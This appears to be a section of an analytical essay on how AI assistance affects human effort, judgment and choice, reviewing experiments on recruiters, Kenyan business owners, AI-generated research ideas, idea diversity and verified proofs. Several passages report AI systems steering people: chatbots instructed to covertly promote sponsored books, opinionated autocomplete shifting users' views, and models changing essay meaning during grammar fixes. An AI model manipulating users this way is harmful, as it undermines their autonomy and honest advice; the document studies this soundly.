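The human in this model is an employee with private interests, while the AI has none. When people choose for themselves, as a sole trader does, their interests are the organisation's, so β is 1 and the two effort conditions become identical. Holding the right to decide therefore adds nothing to a sole trader's incentive to do research, but a better AI still reduces that incentive. With the same costs as in the main example and an AI reliability of 0.5, a sole trader finds the best project 75% of the time, compared with 100% without AI. The trader still saves enough effort to be better off with the AI, with a net payoff of 0.63 against 0.50.

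Effort in the model also means only learning what the projects are worth. The model's AI either has this information or makes no recommendation, and it is never wrong except in the deliberately biased version. But a generative model will usually produce a plausible plan whether or not the plan is any good, so much of the human's work is checking.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a choice closer to this one, in which a person either accepts an AI's answer or works out their own. Accepting is rational if the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is what avoiding the effort is worth to the person, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) Suppose a right answer earns £1, a wrong one loses £1 and avoiding the effort is worth 20p. Someone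 who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI they know to be right only 70% of the time, even though they have the final say.

But people often don't know how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide a limited amount of effort among projects. If the workers judge the AI correctly, a larger AI always improves their total output, because they spend the effort they save on additional projects. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort from each project, and over some range a larger AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, total output still rises, but more slowly. So crowd-out is less of a problem when people have other useful work to do and an accurate idea of what the AI can do.

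In all these models, people calculate whether to withdraw effort. But cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, can happen without such a calculation.

### The recruiters who had a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform, at their usual hourly rates, and asked each to review 44 job applications. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which decisions were right. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

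He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. The two imperfect AIs were prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, not generative models. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and did eight practice cases with it before the 32 that counted. In the table, the figure for each group with an AI is the average of the group without one plus the estimated effect of that AI. The figures leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

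| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate, but the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was larger on a ten-point score that also takes the recruiters' confidence into account, at about 0.2 points, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

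The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better AI weren't noticeably quicker than those with no AI. If the better AI had made them less attentive, as the paper's title suggests, they should have been much quicker. Instead, the weaker AI slowed recruiters down, perhaps because it takes time to settle a disagreement with a doubtful recommendation. This also fits badly with Athey and colleagues' model, in which any useful AI reduces effort.

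The figures for following the AI are also hard to interpret, because "following" may have meant something narrower than agreeing. If recruiters agreed with 53% of the recommendations of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and still reached 75.4% accuracy, they must have caught about 95% of its mistakes while rejecting nearly a third of its correct recommendations. That would be remarkable for people who were right only 72.3% of the time on their own.

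Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who used it made its results about ten points worse. He argues that the company should simply have removed the recruiters from this task. He also notes that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". This wording might have caused the difference in behaviour. If so, a company could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

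The recruiters had the final say in every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether having it made them work harder. It does suggest that how hard people work depends on what they believe about the AI, even when they have the same formal authority.

### Paying people to think, and tests with generative models

Holstein and colleagues tested their own argument with 180 people, who classified distorted images with the help of an image-recognition system. They had five minutes for 30 images, and could accept the system's answer on each one or solve it themselves. The first of three groups earned 6p for every correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the system was unsure of its answer.

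Participants in the first group accepted the system's answer without trying the image themselves about half the time. The bonuses reduced this to 13% in the second group and 20% in the third. Everyone had the same right to decide, but the bonuses changed how often they used it. Some of the extra effort was pretence, however. Participants in the second group often chose to solve an image and then gave the system's answer, and several admitted doing this for the bonus.

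Accuracy differed little between the groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which seems too small to establish with 60 people in each group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay affects whether people try for themselves, but weak evidence that trying improved their decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found that people checking facts made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

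The closest test with generative models is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each task paid $15, and the pay doubled if experienced professionals rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

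Having any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Newer models cut the time per task by about 8% for each year of progress, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. This was despite the models' own output improving steadily with the computing power used to train them. Merali attributes the flat quality to users aiming for a fixed standard and stopping when they reach it.

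This is what effort crowd-out would look like if people used a better model to save time. The pay could also explain it, since people who finished sooner earned more per minute. But the average grade was well below the 5 that earned a bonus, so many participants stopped short of doubling their pay. Some may not have known how to improve the work, or may have made good drafts worse by editing them. Time on a task can't separate these explanations, because a fast worker may have checked a good draft efficiently or not checked it at all. Merali also didn't vary who had the final say, so the experiment can't show whether people would have worked less if the model's version had gone straight to the graders unless the participant objected.

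## Do people pick well among a model's proposals?

Effort helps only people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya who had to make this judgment with their own money at stake. Their businesses ranged from fast-food restaurants to poultry farms.

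In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of the owners, picked at random, a business assistant on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and an owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The researchers warned these owners that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow. The other 318 owners got links to free training guides, which only one of them later mentioned. All the owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the experiment and up to four times after it began.

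The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses were already below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it. Owners above the median may have done over 15% better with it.

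Results for part of a sample are often flukes, because researchers who split their data in enough ways will eventually find a difference. Here the researchers had preregistered the split by earlier performance, along with splits by gender and previous use of ChatGPT, which showed no differences. After a correction for the number of tests, the loss among weaker businesses has a p-value of 0.02, as does the difference between the two groups. The gain among stronger businesses has a p-value of 0.09, so it could more easily be chance. The sizes are also uncertain. The loss was 8% in the 2024 working paper, and the results are weaker on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers consider unsuitable because it gives too much weight to businesses that report no income. The evidence for the loss is therefore fairly strong, but it comes from one experiment with a model from 2023.

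### Similar advice, different choices

The weaker owners might have asked worse questions or received worse answers. Otis and colleagues' online appendix gives figures on both, and on the changes owners later said they made. In the table, the percentages for owners with the assistant are the average for owners without it plus the assistant's estimated effect.

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
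|---|---|---|
| Messages sent (median) | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, without the assistant | 41% | 55% |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, with the assistant | 53% | 50% |

The topics were similar too. The researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's answers. A program trained on the messages of a few hundred people could miss subtle differences in quality, but it would probably have caught large ones.

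Both groups also acted on what they read. Words from the assistant's advice were more likely to appear in an owner's account of changes to the business, even after the researchers allowed for the words in the owner's own questions. But the two groups took up different advice. Weaker owners turned to discounts and advertising, while stronger owners described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts.

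Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at selecting and carrying out advice. But the table shows that without the assistant, stronger businesses mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker ones did, and the assistant only brought the weaker ones up to the same level. So discounts can't be bad advice in general. They may have been wrong for the weaker businesses, or the owners of those businesses may have carried them out badly. The experiment did not measure what any single suggestion earned, so it can't separate a poor choice from poor execution.

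Two conversations in the appendix illustrate how owners chose. A milk seller with a below-median business had lost customers after raising prices and wanted something else to sell. The assistant offered five kinds of product, and the seller typed "5", for other dairy products, then "2", for advice on finding suppliers. When the seller came back, they had no reliable supplier, and their customers disliked the new products. After giving up on yoghurt, the seller asked for more ideas, got five, and typed "3".

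The owner of an above-median fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus also began by typing a number, but in the next message objected to three of the five suggestions. A distinctive menu would raise prices for customers on low incomes, the owner knew little about loyalty schemes, and community events might need capital. The owner later tried one special meal, got fair returns, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. When the assistant recommended asking customers, the owner replied that many were passengers in transit, whose opinions might not be reliable. This owner tested the suggestions against facts the assistant didn't have. However, the researchers picked both conversations as illustrations, and the milk seller was also learning by trying things.

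Earlier experiments with generative AI had mostly found that it helped weaker workers most. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. Someone drafting a press release or answering a customer gets suggestions that are nearly all useful, so it matters little which ones they take. A business owner with an open question gets a mix of good and bad ones. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* therefore advises companies to train people to tell the two apart, instead of just encouraging them to use AI more.

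### Ideas that looked better on paper

The Kenyan owners were mostly in their twenties and new to business, so experts might judge proposals better. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts' judgements of research ideas held up once somebody had carried the ideas out. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written some, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had read the written proposals without knowing which were the model's, and had scored the model's higher.

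For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Another group of experts then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
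|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference could be due to chance, because the study had only 19 human ideas and 24 from the model. So the study is good evidence that the model's ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that they were worse.

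Uneven execution probably doesn't explain the fall. People spent longer carrying out the human ideas than the model's, 113 hours against 94, but reviewers judged both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. To save money, the researchers also used automatic scoring for six of the model's ideas that called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

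The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When reading proposals, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One gave a favourable verdict "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". They almost entirely overlooked problems such as missing comparisons and high costs. Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or used a great deal of computing power.

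The reviewers' errors favoured the model's ideas, whereas random errors would have affected human and model ideas equally. For someone who has to choose from a written list, this bias is worse than ordinary uncertainty, because an acceptance standard based on such scores would let through proposals that read well. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the model's ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be less exciting once carried out. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better in practice, but they may also write more persuasive proposals.

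### From having ideas to checking them

When a model supplies the ideas, more of the human work is this kind of judging. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 54 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to develop a proposal in their own field with a system of language models. One part suggested ideas, another wrote the proposal and a third criticised it. Each participant used one of three versions of the system, which gave them little, moderate or extensive control over these steps.

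In interviews, participants said that having ideas was easy but checking them was laborious. They had to verify citations, assess methods and work out whether a plan was feasible, without having taken part in the reasoning behind it. One called this adopting "a reviewer mindset". Another, whose proposal recommended social network analysis, couldn't tell whether that method suited the question. A third found it easy to accept the text as true because it cited papers and sounded reasonable.

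More control did not noticeably reduce the workload. Average scores on a standard workload index were 50, 53 and 52 in the three versions, and the differences were not statistically significant, although groups of 17 or 18 were too small to reveal any but large ones. Nobody worked without the system, so the only evidence of a shift from inventing to verifying is the participants' comparison with how they usually work. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the checking led anyone to reject a bad idea. The participants' difficulty is still easy to understand, because someone who receives a plan has to work out why the alternatives were rejected, which the person who invented it would usually remember.

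### How often do people find the best option?

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out that success in product development depends on the best idea, not the average one, so it helps to generate many ideas that vary widely in quality. But the best idea is useful only if somebody recognises it. Few studies seem to have directly measured how often people pick the best of several generated options. Most measure whether judges agree with one another instead.

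People barely pick well among research ideas, judging by how often experts agree. *ResearchCube* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing such ideas, cites earlier work by Si and colleagues in which experts agreed on the better of two ideas 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A judge built on Claude 3.5 agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time.

If the quality of ideas and the errors of judges both follow bell curves, and the judges' errors are independent, agreement of 56.1% implies roughly that an expert picks the better of two ideas 64% of the time, and the model judge 58%. Under the same assumptions, an expert choosing a favourite from a longer list gets about 44% of a perfect judge's improvement over a random pick, and the model judge gets about 24%.

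Under these assumptions, judges' picks are much better than random ones, and a longer list still helps. But if judges share the same errors, for instance because polished writing impresses them all, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies. The fall in scores that Si and colleagues found suggests this happens.

Agreement also depends on the material and the method. *ResearchCube* cites another study, by Baek and colleagues, in which models matched human judgements better when they compared two ideas (0.71) than when they scored each idea separately (0.64). People's scores matched one another at 0.83. Because such ratings can be unreliable, *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) averaged three trained people's scores for each of 1,103 ideas and had each of six models rate every idea five times, in a new random order each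 time. The manager at the parcel company works without these precautions, reading one list once in the order the model wrote it.

Tests of model judges often treat human preference as the right answer. *Ideation Arena* (2026) contains over 6,000 pairs of research ideas with experts' preferences. It scores models by how well they predict those preferences, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce any mistakes the experts made.

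Results are more informative when they rest on measured outcomes rather than opinion. The crowdfunding contest in which the best language models beat managers, for example, used the amount of money raised. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) had models propose hypotheses about machine-learning systems, which the researchers could check against benchmarks recording how well many designs and settings perform. Their procedure for selecting hypotheses did better than picking at random from the same proposals. Models may therefore be poor judges of a research plan on paper but good judges when past results resemble the case at hand.

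### When a machine can check the answer

Mathematics offers the clearest test of a proposal, because a proof is either valid or not. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed over 15 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that, given this result, a quantum computer can get by with exponentially fewer reads of its input only if the input has some structure.

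According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system used an unreleased model from Anthropic to find the proof, which came with a complete version in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended conjecture, but that is much easier than checking the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted solution from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. Without a Lean version, experts have to look for any errors in a proof themselves.

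Machine checking also works for proofs too long for a person to read. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

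People can verify a proof without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no one had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, compared one proof to the writing of someone on psychedelics.

A certificate therefore ensures accuracy without adding any human control. People are left to decide which questions deserve an answer and what to do with the results, and Lean can't check those decisions.

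### What makes a proposal easy to judge

Few business decisions have anything like a Lean certificate, but many allow a partial test. The parcel company can measure delivery times before and after it opens a depot. The manager would then know whether deliveries became faster, but not whether the extra speed was worth the rent. The test is most useful if the manager picks the measure before seeing the proposals, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that favours the option they already like.

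When results take time to appear, even a clear measure is hard to interpret, because other things change in the meantime. In the Kenyan experiment, average monthly profits among owners without the assistant rose by 28% between the surveys taken before and after the experiment began. An owner who lost 10% by following bad advice could easily have seen profits rise and concluded that the advice was good. The researchers could detect the loss only because they could compare hundreds of similar businesses. An owner has only one business to judge from, and its profits vary a great deal from month to month.

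The more a trial costs, the fewer proposals a person can judge by results instead of by reading. The fast-food owner could put one new dish on the menu and take it off again. In the study by Si and colleagues, carrying out one idea cost about $2,700 in pay alone, so trying ten would have cost about $27,000. Someone facing that cost has to reject most proposals by reading alone, where the experts' judgement was least reliable. Sometimes a person can try a cheaper version of an expensive option first. The parcel manager could rent a small space for a month before signing a lease on a depot, although a quiet month might reveal little about a busy one.

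Expertise matters most when there is no quick or cheap test. A manager who knows the city may see at once that the proposed depot lies behind a level crossing that closes every ten minutes. Such knowledge is especially valuable because the model is unlikely to have it. But the reviewers of research ideas were experts too, and they still overrated the model's proposals, so knowing a field isn't enough to predict its future results.

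How easily a person can check the options therefore affects how much of the choice is really theirs. A manager may be unable to try the depot, have little experience of depots, and have to wait a year to find out whether it worked. That manager still has the formal authority to pick any of the ten suggestions, but has little basis for choosing except how convincing the model's descriptions sound.

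## Does the model's list of options steer the choice?

A manager who cannot test ten suggestions has to choose from the list as it stands, and the list can steer the choice in three ways. The best option may be missing. One option may come first or have a more attractive description than the others. And working with the model may change the manager's views about what matters.

### What the list leaves out

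Even a manager with perfect judgment can't choose an option that isn't on the list. A long list with a wide spread in quality helps because the manager can discard the bad ideas. But the quality of the best idea also depends on the average quality of the ideas, as *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* explains.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. In this invented example, ideas from the parcel company's drivers score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the model's ideas average 55, with a standard deviation of 8. The table gives the expected score of the best idea on the list.

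| Ideas on the list | Drivers (average 50, spread 15) | Model (average 55, spread 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 | 63 | 62 |
| 10 | 73 | 67 |
| 100 | 88 | 75 |

Each figure is the average plus the standard deviation times a number that grows with the length of the list (0.85 for three ideas, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred). The model is the better source of a single idea, but the drivers are better for a list of three or more. The model can make up for its narrow spread by producing more ideas. The best of its hundred beats the best of the drivers' ten, though the manager has to find that idea among the hundred. If the model repeats itself, so that its ten suggestions contain only three distinct ideas, the best scores about 62 instead of 67.

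The study's data don't show this trade-off in quality. The researchers compared 200 ideas that MBA students came up with in 2021, without AI, with 200 from GPT-4. All were for products that college students could buy for $50 or less, and college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each one. The average likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when GPT-4's prompt included six successful ideas from earlier courses. The spread in ratings was about the same for all three groups, so GPT-4's higher average also gave it more of the top-rated ideas, including 35 of the best 40.

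GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in subject, however. A list of ten laptop stands could still vary widely in quality, but if students don't want laptop stands, all ten fail. The researchers measured variety by how much pairs of ideas differed in meaning, with 0 for identical ideas. They also tested later models and several ways of prompting them.

| Source of 100 ideas | Variety score |
|---|---|
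| Students | 0.77 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain request | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each of 100 separate conversations | 0.45 |

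The paper concludes that no single model came close to the students, but the best ones closed most of the gap. Pooling four models added little to what GPT-4 Turbo achieved alone. Newer models were not always better, and o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 0.50 because so many of its ideas were desk organisers. Asking for bolder ideas made the results worse because many of them relied on scents.

Longer lists covered more of what the students had thought of. As the number of GPT-4o's ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest of the model's fell from 0.55 to 0.48. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. Some student ideas still had no close match, but missing them may not have mattered much, because the student ideas furthest from any of GPT-4's tended to attract fewer buyers. A company looking for something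 unusual has more reason to worry than one that wants a safe product, since people's stated interest may be a poor guide to products unlike any they know.

### When many people ask the same model

A lack of variety does more harm when many people draw on the same source. In *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

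Access to one idea from the model raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4% and their usefulness ratings, which included whether the story was publishable, by 3.7%. Access to up to five ideas raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories also became more alike. A story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, measured on a 100-point scale, rose by 0.9 points with one idea and by 0.7 with up to five. These increases are small but unlikely to be due to chance, and offering more ideas from the same model did little to prevent them.

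Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect on variety. More than 800 volunteers suggested creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, after reading examples. In some groups all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others a few or many came from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Seeing many AI examples made the collection of ideas more varied, and made variety grow faster over successive rounds, but did not make individual ideas more creative.

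The two studies may disagree because their comparison groups differed. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, participants without AI examples read one another's ideas, which can make a group converge, so ChatGPT's examples added material from outside the group. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers read nobody's ideas. A model may therefore broaden the search of a team whose members have seen only one another's ideas, but narrow the search of people who would otherwise have thought independently.

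More recent work still finds a loss of variety. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. AI-generated ideas made the collection less varied, while writers who used AI only to explain their own metaphors kept nearly all the variety. Dong and Yakura then tried to replace the writers with models playing people of the same backgrounds. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75.3% of the unaided writers' variety. Increasing the randomness of the output added variety up to a point, but at the one setting beyond that point, about one word in seven was gibberish.

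Personas had worked much better for product ideas. They may have done worse here because each simulated writer answered separately, and a model that cannot see its earlier answers cannot avoid repeating them. GPT-4o's very low score for ideas from separate conversations fits this explanation. It also suggests that a user may see a varied list without realising that thousands of others have received much the same one. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged, with a strong leaning towards digital and technological solutions. If every parcel company in a city asks for ways to speed up deliveries, several may end up with the same route-planning app.

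An individual writer has little reason to avoid using AI ideas. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, these ideas made the collection of metaphors less varied, but readers gave higher ratings to the metaphors written with them, so each writer benefited.

### What comes first and what sounds best

Few experiments seem to have tested how the order of a chatbot's suggestions affects people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Those who noticed a bias named the books they thought were promoted. The last column of the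 table gives the average share of the named books that were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, first in the list, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
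| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had a modest effect. Random choice would give 20%, and the difference between the chatbot's neutral list and the search engine could be chance. Wording had a much larger effect, since the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% means at least a third of participants chose differently because of how the chatbot presented the books. Telling people about the promotion through warnings and labels did not reliably protect them, because the drop could be chance.

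The participants don't seem to have been unhappy with their choices. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, roughly a third kept it in every group, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it was only about five percentage points lower in the persuasion groups. By this rough measure, the choices were no worse, even though the sponsor had caused many of them.

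A company's own assistant will rarely have instructions to promote one option, so these figures show the possible effect of wording rather than its usual effect. In a product-choice experiment, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that changing the order of the options shifted people's choices by 4 points, which could be chance, and adding a persuasive sentence shifted them by 9.9 points. Good style by itself may matter less. In the product-idea study, a model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, and interest in buying them barely changed. But steering can happen without a sponsor. In an experiment that ProMarket describes, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more, even when they did not get better products.

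Order probably matters more on a long list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares language models with people who chose among 48 songs in an earlier experiment, and suggests that people favoured the top of the list because they did not explore all of it. However, the more popular songs were also at the top, so the effects of position and popularity are hard to separate.

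Order can also affect which option the model recommends. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models picked one hotel from a list of five. On average, they recommended the fifth 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, but for one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first hotel's advantage was about 26 points. A manager who pastes in five carriers' quotes could therefore get a different recommendation by changing their order, and the answer would not show that the order had mattered.

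An assistant can narrow the options before it lists any. Bocconi University gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant, and the assistant responds by asking about meat or fish, elegant or informal, and budget. Each question is reasonable, but a user who would happily have walked to the nearest place has now ruled it out. Clarifying questions that help a manager define a goal can narrow the options in the same way.

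### Writing with a model can change people's views

In Agrawal and colleagues' account, people judge how much each outcome matters. That is less reassuring if the model changes what they judge to matter. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers set it to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

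Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are small, but the task took about six minutes.

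Laziness explains only part of the change in what people wrote. The assistant wrote just 11.5% of their sentences in full, and even people who spent four to six minutes writing tended to favour its position. When the assistant supported their own view, 10% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people. In the first, suggestions that favoured standardised testing moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a fixed list had a weaker effect. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions on issues such as the death penalty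 and fracking weeks beforehand, and found that people moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether the shift lasts.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but attitudes shifted just as much. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

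Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that people who knew an AI system could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations meant to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps doubt helps most when people know they are reading a recommendation or an argument, and someone accepting half a sentence from an assistant may not think of it as either.

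For the parcel manager, reading ten options is therefore less of a concern than drafting the business case with an assistant afterwards, because the options resemble the fixed list, which had the weaker effect. A manager who writes the case for a new depot while the assistant keeps suggesting phrases about sustainability may come to care more about emissions than speed.

These assistants had a deliberate slant, which ordinary ones lack. But models can change what people express without any such instruction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise essays that students had written in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning, mostly in a common direction. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model correcting the grammar removed "perhaps" and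 added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

In a separate experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that those who had a model write much of their essay took a neutral position nearly 70% more often. This is weaker evidence, because participants decided how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more.

### Doesn't every adviser narrow the choice?

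A model's list of options can steer the choice, but so can a consultant's three plans, the first page of search results, or a colleague's suggestion of whatever worked last time. People who control which proposals reach a vote have always had power over the outcome. Someone working alone also leaves out most of the possibilities, usually without noticing, so the fair comparison is between the model's list and the list the person would otherwise have had.

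By that standard, a model can widen the choice. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people facing a personal decision met AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system added a third option to the two they had named, consideration of alternatives beyond those two rose more than sevenfold. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a small pilot study, asked people whether a company should disclose a problem with a product. Those who had to use AI considered more perspectives than those for whom it was optional or unavailable, although all three groups reached similar conclusions.

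The book experiment also does not show that chatbots are more persuasive than human advisers. It compared the chatbot with a search engine without a sales pitch, and no human bookseller took part. A good bookseller might have sold the sponsored book to six in ten customers too.

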